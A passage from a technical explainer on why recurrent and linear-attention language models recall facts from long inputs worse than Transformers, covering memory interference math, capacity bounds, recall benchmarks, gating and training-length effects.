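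The earlier example with the notebook and the umbrella had perpendicular keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now add a wallet with the key (0.6, 0.8). The notebook is in the kitchen, the umbrella in the office and the wallet in the car. The wallet's key overlaps with the notebook's by 0.6 and with the umbrella's by 0.8, so each query returns a mixture of places:

| Query | Kitchen | Office | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
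| Notebook | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Umbrella | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wallet | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every answer includes some interference, but the largest number in each row is still in the right place. Mistakes begin when the interference adds up. If the umbrella is also in the kitchen, the wallet query returns 1.4 for the kitchen and 1 for the car, so the largest number is now in the wrong place.

The delta rule, which erases before it writes, doesn't make more room. If the model uses it to write the wallet's place in the original example, the wallet query returns only the car. But the umbrella query then returns 0.36 for the office and 0.8 for the car, so storing the newest fact has made the model lose an older one. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Triadic Linear Attention* that forgetting and the delta rule improve how a model manages its table but don't enlarge it.

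Real keys are longer, often with 128 numbers per head. Suppose the memory holds n facts whose keys are random vectors of length 1. The query for fact j returns

o = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_i · k_j) v_i

The first term is the right answer, and the other n−1 terms are noise. The overlap between two random keys averages zero, and its square averages 1/d. If the values also have length 1 and are roughly perpendicular, the squared lengths of the noise terms add up, so the total noise has length about √((n−1)/d). With d = 128, the noise is about a third as long as the answer when the memory holds 14 facts, equally long at 129 facts, and twice as long at 513.

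Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, derive the same square-root law for a related memory. By their formula, the memory needs about 9.3 dimensions per fact for its output to have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the right value. The formula also includes noise from keys that resemble each other, which adding dimensions does not reduce. If ten other facts have keys that overlap with the right one by 0.5, the similarity can't exceed about 0.53, however large the memory is. Contracts that each have their own delivery date could easily produce such keys, unless the model has learned keys that tell the contracts apart. Zhang and colleagues tested their formula on representations of photographs and medical scans, not on language models.

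A clean output is more than a language model needs, though, since it only has to rank the right token first. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the limit for that easier goal when keys and values are random. The best possible d × d table can rank the right value first for all n facts up to roughly

d² = 2n ln n

For d = 128, this is about 1,160 facts, nine times as many as the table could return exactly. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies the same optimum by a different method. Both analyses concern the best possible table, built with all the facts available at once. A recurrent layer has to write facts one at a time as it reads, so it may well do worse.

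In the 64 MiB model, each layer has a table of 256 × 4,096 numbers. If its keys have 256 dimensions, a layer can return at most 256 facts exactly. All 32 layers together could return at most 8,192, provided no two stored the same fact. That is almost 4,000 times fewer than the 31.6 million tokens estimated by counting bits, because each fact takes up 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits, while 17 bits are enough to identify a token. Accepting the best match instead of an exact one would raise the 8,192 limit considerably, but the model would have to learn to spread its facts well enough to reach it.

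### Copying and phone books

Jelassi and colleagues also tested whether trained models differ as the theory predicts. They trained Transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-memory model. In a second test, they trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The Transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and one with a special position encoding copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

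The Transformers appear to copy by lookup. They take the last few letters they have written, find the same letters in the input, and write whichever letter comes next there. To test this, the researchers planted repeated sequences in the strings. Repeats of up to four letters had little effect on accuracy, but repeats of five or more, which would send such a lookup to the wrong place, lowered it. Lookup works only if the original letters are still available, and a recurrent model has discarded them.

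Public models showed the same gap. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of Transformers, with Mamba models of similar size that were trained on the same dataset and generally had slightly lower perplexity. They gave each model a passage of web text twice, followed by the passage's first word, and checked whether the model would complete a third copy. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

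In the phone-book test, the prompt listed names and numbers in lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and then asked for one person's number. With about 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia again beat the largest Mamba. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, or less than 300 bytes, so Mamba failed far below its capacity in bits. A phone book is also hard for a matrix memory, because all the entries look alike and any of them could be the one requested.

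The difference on the artificial copying and phone-book tasks also appeared in ordinary reading comprehension. On questions about short paragraphs, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Mamba did about equally well. As the paragraphs got longer, Mamba's scores fell faster than Pythia's.

### Recall and the size of the state

Predicting ordinary text requires this kind of lookup fairly often. If an article introduces someone as Tim Rice and later mentions "Tim", a model that remembers the pair can predict the surname. To measure how much this matters, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (*Zoology*, 2023) trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, an older efficient design that combines tokens using the same filters for every input. They then singled out tokens that completed a pair already seen in the text but rare in the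 training data.

These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention and the gated convolutions. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a lower perplexity on these tokens than a convolution model twenty times its size.

Earlier small tests did not reveal the weakness. They gave the model a list of pairs and a single question, with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols, and gated convolutions solved them perfectly. *Zoology* introduced a harder version, multi-query associative recall. The input might be K 7 P 2 T 9, followed by the queries T, K and P, and the model has to answer 9, 7 and 2. With a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, two-layer attention models solved the task at every length tested from 64 to 512 tokens, using vectors of 64 numbers. The gated convolutions did not exceed 90% accuracy unless their vectors had at least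 as many numbers as the input had tokens.

In their 2024 work on recall and throughput, Arora and colleagues used the same task to plot recall against memory size. They trained six kinds of model on inputs of 256 tokens, tested them on inputs of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs, and varied the settings that determine memory size. Within each kind of model, a larger memory almost always meant better recall. At equal memory sizes, recall differed a lot between designs. Among the existing designs, Mamba had the best recall with a small memory, and gated convolutions did much worse. Their own model, Based, which combines linear attention with a 64-token sliding window, did better than Mamba.

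They also proved that any recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to the length of the input to solve the task. A better design can get more recall from the same memory, but it can't avoid the trade-off between memory and recall. Because the memory per user limits how many users a chip can serve, a developer who enlarges the state to improve recall gives up some of the speed that made the model attractive.

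Designs have improved since those experiments, but the trade-off still appears in current models. Sieberling and colleagues enlarged the state of Gated DeltaNet by storing each value under a pair of keys instead of one, which multiplies the state's size while adding very few parameters. In a small recall test with plain linear attention, each doubling of the state roughly doubled the number of key-value pairs the model could recall. They then trained language models with about 380 million parameters on the same data, extended all their context lengths to 64,000 tokens, and compared them with a Transformer. The recall score is an average over six tasks, some of which require copying details from documents.

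| Model | Memory | Perplexity on books, first 4,000 tokens | Perplexity on books, 16,000 to 64,000 tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12.6 MB per 1,000 tokens | 15.39 | 13.92 | 41.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 6.3 MB | 15.03 | 14.15 | 26.2 |
| State twice as large | 12.6 MB | 14.90 | 13.95 | 28.4 |
| State four times as large | 25.2 MB | 14.80 | 13.79 | 31.1 |
| State eight times as large | 50.3 MB | 14.79 | 13.74 | 33.1 |

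Recall rises each time the state doubles in size. The largest version has lower perplexity than the Transformer on distant parts of a book, but its recall is more than eight points lower, so the two measures rank these models in opposite order.

Size alone doesn't explain the remaining gap, because at 4,000 tokens the Transformer's cache takes up about as much memory as the largest state in the table. How the state is enlarged also matters. When Sieberling and colleagues quadrupled its size by conventional means, such as longer value vectors, recall reached only 27.3 to 28.5. In some cases, the extra parameters these methods required had to be taken from elsewhere in the model, which probably hurt recall.

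At 1.3 billion parameters, an eightfold larger state raised recall from 36.1 to 44.4. It also made training about 30% slower.

### The impossibility triangle

In *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, Zhou (2026) proves that no model can have all three of these properties: computation per token that does not grow with the length of the text, memory that does not grow with it, and a number of recallable facts that grows in proportion to it. Zhou also sorts 52 published architectures by which of the three they give up.

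The proof extends the counting argument from copying whole texts to answering single questions, and it allows for mistakes. Suppose the text contains n keys, each paired with a random value from a vocabulary of V, and the model answers a question about any one of them correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. Its state must then contain at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits of information about each value. The values are independent, so these amounts add up, and the total can't exceed the size of the state. For a state of B bits, this gives

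n ≤ B / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

The length of the text doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer text can't raise the number of facts the model recalls.

The proof never uses the first property. A fixed-size memory rules out this kind of recall, however much computation the model spends on each token. The third side of the triangle comes from a model that rereads the entire text for every question. It can answer correctly with a small working memory, but only because the text remains in storage that Zhou doesn't count as part of the state. So the conflict is mainly between memory and recall, and "triangle" makes it sound more symmetrical than it is.

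The paper's experiments are very small. The models had two layers with vectors of 64 numbers, the vocabulary had 32 symbols, and no input exceeded 64 tokens. Zhou ran everything with a single random seed. The table shows the largest number of pairs each model recalled with at least 90% accuracy.

| Model | 32-token inputs | 64-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 | 16 |
| Gated linear attention | 9 | 4 |
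| Plain linear attention | 3 | 1 |
| Mamba | 1 | 1 |

The last three models each had a 65,536-bit state but recalled very different numbers of pairs. A Mamba with a state four times as large still recalled only one pair from 32-token inputs. This ranking contradicts that of Arora and colleagues, in which Mamba used its memory best among the existing designs. Mamba's poor recall here is therefore more likely to come from the training set-up than from a limit of the architecture.

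Zhou also reports that every model used less than 0.1% of its theoretical capacity. That figure is weak evidence of how well the models use their states. The bound for plain linear attention is 18,724 pairs, but each pair takes three tokens, so a 32-token input has room for only ten. Even a perfect model would have scored about 0.05%. The theorem is sound at any scale, but the models in these experiments had to store too few pairs to test it.

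### Why written reasoning does not remove the limit

Writing out its reasoning before it answers gives a model more computation, but this can't make up for a small memory when the answer is long, as an earlier section explained. The proof there counted possible answers, so it proves little about questions with one-word answers, which are the kind usually asked about long documents.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, use an argument from communication theory to show that reasoning can't recover information about a text that the model's state has lost. Suppose Alice has the text and Bob has a question about it. Alice runs the model on the text and sends Bob only the resulting state. Bob then gives the model his question and lets it reason for any number of steps. If the model always answers correctly, the state must contain the answer to every question Bob might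 have asked, because Alice didn't know which one he had. For n independent facts, that requires a number of bits proportional to n. Longer reasoning doesn't reduce this requirement, because everything the model writes after receiving the question comes from the state and the question.

Wen and colleagues consider tasks that require a model to name the token at a given position, recall the value paired with a given key, or decide whether a given word occurs more than a certain number of times. They prove that a recurrent model fails at each of these tasks on long enough texts if its memory grows more slowly than the text, no matter how much the model writes. They also prove that a Transformer of constant size can do all of them.

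The limit also applies to some problems that don't look like recall. In one, the model reads a list of connections between points and must say whether they form a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. Suppose Alice's part of the list attaches each of many points to one of two hubs, and Bob's part adds a single connection between two neighboring points. If those two points are attached to different hubs, the new connection joins everything into one tree. If they share a hub, it creates a loop and leaves the other hub cut off. The answer depends on whether the two points share a hub, so Alice's state must contain this information for every pair that Bob could pick.

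Wen and colleagues trained small models (at most 2 million parameters) on this problem, using graphs of 16 to 64 points. Neither Mamba nor a Transformer could solve it without written reasoning. With reasoning, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. When the models could search the input, both were almost perfect, which fits the theory that retrieval or a single attention layer removes the limit.

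Written reasoning helps recurrent models when a problem is hard to compute. Wen and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that it lets models of constant size solve problems they otherwise couldn't. So a recurrent model that reasons at length may do much better on a math problem but no better on a question about page 3 of a contract if its memory no longer holds that page.

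### When a summary is enough

Few people want a language model to recite random letters. One objection to these results is that most reading tasks need a summary of the text, and a good summary is far smaller than the text. People can discuss the plot of a novel after forgetting most of its sentences.

The reply holds if the model can identify what it will need as it reads. Jelassi and colleagues tested this with two versions of a task in which the model received a long string and a short sequence from it, and had to give the letters that followed that sequence. When the short sequence came after the string, the fixed-memory models did badly on strings longer than the 30 tokens they had trained on. When the short sequence came first, they were perfect at every length tested and beat some of the Transformers, because they could store the sequence, ignore everything that didn't match, and keep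 only the answer.

Many real tasks resemble the version with the question first. A system that scans millions of log lines for one kind of error has its target before it starts reading. So does a model that judges whether reviews are positive, because its task is always the same. That model only needs to keep a running estimate of the sentiment.

Redundancy in the text also helps. Zhou acknowledges that random pairs are a worst case, since natural language has structure that a model can exploit. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words in the web passages they used to test copying, Pythia and Mamba both got worse, but Mamba declined much more, and even the largest Mamba scored zero on 300-token passages. When the words were in normal order, grammar and common phrases had evidently let Mamba reconstruct some of what it hadn't stored. This ability can also make a lost detail hard to notice,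 because a model can fill the gap with something plausible.

A summary fails when the question comes later and could be about any of many unrelated details. For example, a model can easily count how often one word appears if the word is given in advance, but Wen and colleagues proved that it cannot do so for whichever word the user names at the end.

Many documents contain both kinds of information. A model reading a supply contract can guess that someone will ask about the delivery date and the penalty for lateness, which take almost no space to store. But if the contract also lists prices for 5,000 parts and the user could ask about any of them, the model must have stored every price. The prices might fill only 12 kilobytes in an ordinary file, but each part needs its own key, and 5,000 is about twenty times as many keys as one layer of the 64 MiB model can separate exactly.

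## Recall that would fit in memory but is not learned

A list of 5,000 part prices may be too large for a fixed-size memory, but recurrent models also lose information that would fit in their memory many thousands of times over. In the phone-book test, Mamba failed with about 70 entries, whose numbers take up less than 300 bytes. That model dates from 2023 and had 2.8 billion parameters, so a larger one with better training might have succeeded.

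To find out, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them on a trillion tokens of the same filtered web text. Sixteen were Transformers modeled on Llama. The other 48 were recurrent models that used Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or gated linear attention, which fades old material and adds new but has no delta rule. Half the models of each type had Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

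Comparisons between such designs often vary several things at once. For example, Mamba-2 has twice as much recurrent memory as gated linear attention when both use their default settings. Allen-Zhu gave all three recurrent designs the same amount of memory, the same heads and the same division of parameters, and trained every configuration at its two or three best learning rates. If anything, the training conditions favored the recurrent models over the Transformers. The recurrent models took two to three times as many training steps on the same number of tokens, and at the two smaller sizes they trained on sequences three to four times as long.

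### Five birth years

The test prompt states the birth years of five people, in sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", and ends with a question about the first person's birth year. Unrelated text from Wikipedia separates the statements, and only its length varies. The answer requires no reasoning or outside knowledge, and guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. The question is about the first person because a model could answer correctly about the last person by copying the year nearest the question, without matching the name.

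The table gives accuracy for the models with 8 billion parameters.

| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Best recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% (with Canon layers) | 50.2% |

Smaller recurrent models did worse at 500 tokens, where the lowest score was 72.5%. At 2,000 tokens, no recurrent model of any size exceeded 73.3%. Both lengths are well within every model's training length. The 4,000-token result is harder to interpret because the statements and the question can make the prompt slightly longer than the 8B models' training length of 4,096 tokens.

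The delta rule gave no consistent advantage on this kind of task, although it ought to help because it corrects what the memory returns for a given key. At 3 billion parameters, with Canon layers and 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, Gated DeltaNet scored 54.9% and the simpler gated linear attention scored 71.4%.

Allen-Zhu also tested a question that takes one more step than simple recall. The prompt gives birth years for three people, matches each with someone else of the same age, and asks when one of these matched people was born. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning. Even with no unrelated text in the prompt, the 8B Transformers reached only about 50%, although they keep a complete record of the input, and every other model scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Simple recall is almost perfect at that length, so the difficulty lies in the extra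 step.

### Why the usual tests miss it

Every 8B recurrent model had a higher average score on 13 standard benchmarks than the plain Transformer, and the best one (68.2) also beat the Transformer with Canon layers (67.7). All the recurrent models had lower perplexity than the plain Transformer on Wikipedia articles. In one pair of trained models, Gated DeltaNet scored 67.9 on the benchmarks and the Transformer scored 67.1, but on the birth-year recall task with 2,000 tokens of other text, Gated DeltaNet scored 68.2% and the Transformer scored 98.2%.

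Standard benchmarks mostly test what a model learned in training, and recurrent models are good at that. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments with small networks, recurrent models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than Transformers. Tests that supply a passage show the weakness in recall, though less clearly. On BABILong, the best 8B Transformer scored 55.3 and the best recurrent model scored 44.8.

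Needle tests did not detect this recall failure. With 500 tokens of text, every configuration scored at least 99.4%, and the 8B versions of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet still scored 100% on the easiest needle test at 8,000 tokens, twice their training length. Unlike a needle test's sentence about a magic number, a birth year resembles the encyclopedia text around it. Allen-Zhu also tested cities, college names and full birth dates, and recall was imperfect for all of them.

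### Why memory size is an unlikely cause

Each 8B recurrent model has a memory of 32 tables of 256 × 4,096 numbers, the same size as that of the 64 MiB model in the earlier calculations. Storing five birth years from a range of 60 takes about 30 bits, plus whatever the model needs to tell five names apart. Allen-Zhu therefore considers a memory shortage unlikely and thinks the problem is learning.

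The model's memory is large enough to hold the whole text, not just the information about those five people. The question could be about anything in the text, so the model has to keep everything that someone might ask about, including the names and dates in the Wikipedia text. At 17 bits per token, 2,000 tokens stored word for word take up 34,000 bits, less than one part in 15,000 of the model's memory.

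A matrix memory can't use its bits that efficiently, so it matters how much it can hold after training. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single recurrent layer only to recall arbitrary pairs. Its state had 131,072 numbers, an eighth as many as one layer of the 8B models. The layer correctly recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens. The number of pairs a layer could recall grew roughly in proportion to the size of its state, and changing the number of parameters or the layout of the heads made little difference.

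The same researchers showed how much learning a task can change a model's use of the same memory. They gave a pretrained DeltaNet (a recurrent model with the delta rule but no fading) a passage of 4,096 tokens, then had it predict a second copy token by token. It was right about 50% of the time, hardly better than if it had never seen the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, it was right 99.8% of the time, but its accuracy on text it had not already read fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

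A recurrent model has a harder task to learn than a Transformer, which keeps every token and only needs to learn to look things up. If a recurrent layer wrote all 2,000 tokens into its table under random keys of 128 numbers, then by the interference formula given earlier, the noise would be about four times the magnitude of the answer. To avoid this, the layer has to learn to write irrelevant tokens weakly, or to give the facts keys that the other tokens don't interfere with.

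Ordinary text contains few examples that require recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that tokens completing a rare pair seen earlier in the same context made up 1.7% of a sample of educational web pages. (The earlier figure of 6.4% came from a different text collection and tokenizer.) Their recurrent models' prediction error was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than a Transformer's on those tokens, and almost the same on the rest. The gap was widest, at 0.52 to 0.85, when a rare token and the token before it appeared together again at least 512 tokens later. A model can get most of the available reduction in error without becoming good at recall.

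### Choosing what to keep before the question

The birth-year question comes at the end, after the model has selected what to store. In the string-lookup task described earlier, fixed-memory models did far better when the query came first. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) studied how the order of query and text affects how much memory a model needs.

In one task, the model reads two lists and has to name the item that appears in both. It must store the first list to check the second against it, so the memory it needs depends on the length of the first list. Recurrent models did better when the shorter list came first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with less memory.

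The paper's remedy is to put the document and the question into the prompt twice. During the second reading, the model already has the question and can store what is relevant to it. Without further training, this raised accuracy on six reading tasks by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models. It doubles the length of the prompt, but that increases computation less for a recurrent model than for a Transformer.

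It is tempting to take the 11 points as the cost of having to choose blindly. But a Transformer gained almost as much:

| Model (1.3 billion parameters, same 50 billion training tokens) | One reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |

A Transformer keeps everything it reads, so its ten-point gain must come from something other than better choices about what to store. Any model that reads from left to right may process the document better once it has the question. So only a small part of Mamba's gain is clearly due to better choices about what to store. Mamba was also still 11 points behind after two readings, which suggests that receiving the question late is only part of its problem. Arora and colleagues also proved that, even with repetition, a model needs memory in proportion to the shorter list in the two-list task.

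### How fast the memory fades

Most recurrent models fade old material as they read, a mechanism known as gating. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, argue that it can keep a model from learning to recall at all, even when the memory is large enough. They analyze a simplified version of a Mamba layer in which everything fades at a constant rate. After Δ tokens, a fact has the strength

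α = exp(−Δ/τ)

where τ is the number of tokens after which about 37% of the original strength remains.

Their task offers the model a shortcut. There are P items, each with a usual label of plus or minus. The prompt lists some items with their labels, but a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, and the model has to report the label that the prompt gives. A model that has memorized the usual labels is right most of the time without using the prompt. At the start of training, the model begins to learn both approaches, and the ratio of their growth rates is

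recall / memorization = P α² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

With 32 items and one label in ten flipped, recall grows ten times as fast as memorization if the fact does not fade (α = 1). If only a tenth of its strength is left (α = 0.1), recall grows a third as fast.

A model that relies on memorization does eventually learn to recall, but the time this takes grows roughly as 1 / (α log(1/α)). Since α shrinks exponentially with distance, this can take very long. If τ is 100 tokens and the rule holds exactly, learning to recall a fact from 1,000 tokens back takes about 75 times as long as from 500 tokens back. In an experiment with up to 512 key-value pairs, where memorized answers were right 43% of the time, a Mamba-2 model with its standard starting values still relied on memorization after 100,000 training steps. Versions that started with weak fading learned the task almost perfectly.

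Switching off the fading creates a different problem, because every irrelevant item then stays in memory at full strength. By the paper's formula for this case, a layer with keys of 128 numbers gets the label wrong about 16% of the time with 129 items in the prompt and 36% of the time with 1,024, compared with 50% for guessing. Some fading is therefore necessary on long inputs, but it limits how far back the layer can reach. By the paper's main proposition on long inputs, the greatest distance from which the layer can retrieve a fact, at any given error rate, is proportional to τ times a factor that grows only logarithmically with key length. This distance doesn't depend on the length of the text, so once a text is much longer than τ, the layer can keep processing more of it but can retrieve facts only from the recent part.

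Real models such as Mamba and gated linear attention are more flexible than this, because their rate of fading depends on the current token. A model could learn to stop fading while it reads irrelevant text, but there is some evidence that models often don't. When Tong and colleagues trained small Mamba-2 models on a logic task, the typical τ hardly moved from its starting value, from 297 tokens to 315 in one case and from 17 to 14 in another. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers with equal memory to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention, which never fades, got 91.4% right, while Kimi Delta Attention, the refined Gated DeltaNet used in Kimi Linear, got 48.5%. Many of Kimi Delta Attention's columns had not learned to retain what they stored.

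That ranking didn't hold for ordinary text, however. Among the language models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained, Kimi Delta Attention had the best recall of the four recurrent designs. Weaker fading also seems to have a modest practical effect. Tong and colleagues reduced the rate of fading in a pretrained Mamba model with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it to choose software tools from a list in the prompt. With weaker fading, the model chose somewhat more accurately and was less likely to call a tool that wasn't on the list.

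### The few heads that retrieve

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for the parts of trained models that retrieve information when answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must both identify the correct option and look up that option's letter. They found that this takes two steps. A "gather" head condenses each option into the vector of the option's last token, and in a later layer an "aggregate" head compares those summaries and passes on the one that fits.

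This depends on very few heads. In a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B, one gather head and one aggregate head were enough to score 66% on multiple-choice questions. Disabling either head reduced the score to about 25%, which is chance, but did not change scores on tests of general knowledge. The two heads also help the full model look up a value in a list of 20 pairs. Its accuracy was 85.6% with both heads, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

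Recurrent models develop the same two steps, but their aggregate heads pick up some of the surrounding tokens along with the right summary. They also need more of these heads and still do worse. The cut-down Llama reached 98% of its full MMLU score with one aggregate head, whereas a model based on the original Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

Bick and colleagues built a recurrent imitation of Llama by training each layer separately to reproduce the original's output. The imitation scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring one of Llama's attention heads raised the MMLU score to 44%, and restoring the whole layer containing that head raised the score to 50%. Restoring most of the other layers had little effect or lowered the score.

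Difficulty in learning to select information sharply explains the evidence from Bick and colleagues better than their own explanation, the fixed-size memory of recurrent models. A typical exam question with four options is very short, which is hard to reconcile with a memory limit. Allen-Zhu's results also fit a learning difficulty. The 8B recurrent models scored 61.3 to 64.0 on MMLU and the plain Transformer scored 60.6, so recurrent models can evidently learn this kind of lookup with enough training.

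It remains unclear whether the facts are missing from the memory or the model fails to read them out, and Allen-Zhu says that the birth-year scores can't settle this. One way to investigate is to look for the answer in the model's internal vectors. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, trained simple classifiers to work out, from the vector of the prompt's last token, which document or key-value pair held the answer. On prompts of 2,000 tokens, they got these results:

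| Model | Accuracy from the best layer | Accuracy from the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (Transformer) | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 55.7% | 41.7% |

Both models lose similar amounts of information between their best layer and their last. Most of Mamba's disadvantage is already present at its best layer, so it must arise earlier, when the model stores the facts or first retrieves them. Accuracy was much higher on 300-token prompts (93.0% at Mamba's last layer), but those prompts also contained fewer items to choose from.

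Hoang and colleagues also measured how similar the vectors of different tokens are. In the Transformers, the vectors are very similar through most layers and become distinct again near the end. In Mamba-2.8B, they start out distinct and become similar in the later layers. A randomly initialized Transformer also showed high similarity, but a randomly initialized Mamba-2 did not, so training seems to produce the similarity in recurrent models. Nobody has directly linked this similarity to lost facts, but if it does contribute, training the models differently might help them retain more facts.

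### What more or better training could change

If the problem is learning, training a model differently should improve its recall without any change to its memory. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this on models with about 340 million parameters. For the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicted better with distant context. They kept the amount of training and the size of the state the same. On average across four recurrent designs, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 points, while perplexity on ordinary text got worse by 2.0.

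A Kimi Delta Attention model trained this way from the beginning reached 48.9% on those extraction tasks, close to the 52.1% of a Transformer with ordinary training. The special training also improved the Transformer, so the recurrent model was further behind a Transformer trained the same way. On a set of needle tests, the special training raised the recurrent model's score from 37.2% to 54.4%, but it made recurrent models worse in some combinations of test, wording and length.

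Larger models also do better, at least on short inputs. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the lowest score among the recurrent models in Allen-Zhu's test was 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters and 94.9% at 8 billion. The trend is less clear with 2,000 tokens. Gated linear attention with Canon layers rose from 48.3% to 71.4% and then fell to 66.6% as the models grew. The 3B models had trained on sequences of about 12,000 tokens and the 8B models on only 4,096, which may explain the drop.

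Allen-Zhu concedes that much longer training, perhaps on 10 trillion tokens, or a better mix of data might let recurrent models recall reliably within 4,000 tokens. Meta has already trained at that scale, using about 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. The birth-year test also used models straight from pretraining, without the fine-tuning that commercial models receive. Allen-Zhu expects such fine-tuning to sharpen existing skills more than it adds missing ones. The DeltaNet that learned to copy is a partial counterexample, though it lost much of its ability to predict new text in the process. However, Allen-Zhu thinks even much longer training is unlikely to let recurrent layers replace attention over a million tokens.

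## How training length limits use of the input

The recurrent models in Allen-Zhu's test lost birth years on inputs well within their training length. The design of a recurrent model doesn't limit the length of its input, because it can apply the same update at token 200,000 as at token 2,000. But training adjusts that update only on sequences up to the training context length, so it may not work on longer ones.

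### Matched models past their training length

Huang (2024), in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, compared Mamba-2, a Transformer, and a hybrid of the two, each with 2.7 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same data, in sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The table gives their average RULER scores.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
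| Mamba-2 | 38.5% | 32.9% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Hybrid | 39.1% | 30.4% | 12.9% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Transformer | 46.6% | 36.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

All three models scored poorly even at 1,000 tokens, and current models are far better, so only the way their scores fell as the input grew is still of interest. The Transformer failed almost completely once the input exceeded its training length. Transformers usually encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, and distances of more than 2,000 tokens produce rotations that never occurred in training. Mamba-2 has no such encoding and declined more gradually, but it still lost about 60% of its score the first time the input length doubled and nearly all of it by 16,000 tokens.

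These averages hide large differences between needle positions. Huang also tested RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrent layers with sliding-window attention, at twice its listed training length. The model found no needles at the start of the text or 20% or 40% of the way through, but at least 96% of those from the midpoint onward. So although it averaged 57%, it could use only the second half of its input. At its training length, Mamba-2 found 59% of needles at the very start and 66% at the very end, but only 31% to 40% in between. The matched Transformer had a similar dip in the middle.

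The text surrounding the needle mattered even more. At 4,000 tokens, twice its training length, Mamba-2 found between 57% and 80% of needles when the filler was one repeated sentence. When the filler was essays, it found none at any position Huang tested, including the end, right before the question. The hybrid still found 26% to 59% of the needles in essays.

### Fading that suits only the training length

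One explanation is that information from early tokens fades away before the model reaches the question. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, worked this out for the original Mamba. The influence of token j on the output at token i includes the factor

exp( A (Δ_{j+1} + … + Δ_i) )

where A is a negative number fixed by training and each Δ is a positive step size that depends on the token. Every token the model reads adds another positive term to the sum, so the factor keeps shrinking. Suppose that a fact retains 10% of its strength after 2,000 tokens, which may be enough for the model to use it. At the same average rate, after 16,000 tokens it retains 0.1⁸, or one part in a hundred million.

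Ben-Kish and colleagues measured how far back in the text small Mamba models drew information for their outputs. The average distance grew with input length but fell steeply as a share of it. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, two of the 24 layers handled most of the long-range dependencies, and the sum of step sizes in those two layers rose exponentially with input length. Most other layers handle local patterns, so it does no harm if earlier input fades quickly in them.

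Their remedy, DeciMamba, makes the model skip tokens. A token with a step size near zero hardly changes the state, so the step size can also serve as an importance score. In the layers with the longest reach, DeciMamba keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and drops the rest before they enter the state. Because the state is updated fewer times, less of the earlier input fades from it. Reading a long prompt also takes about half the time.

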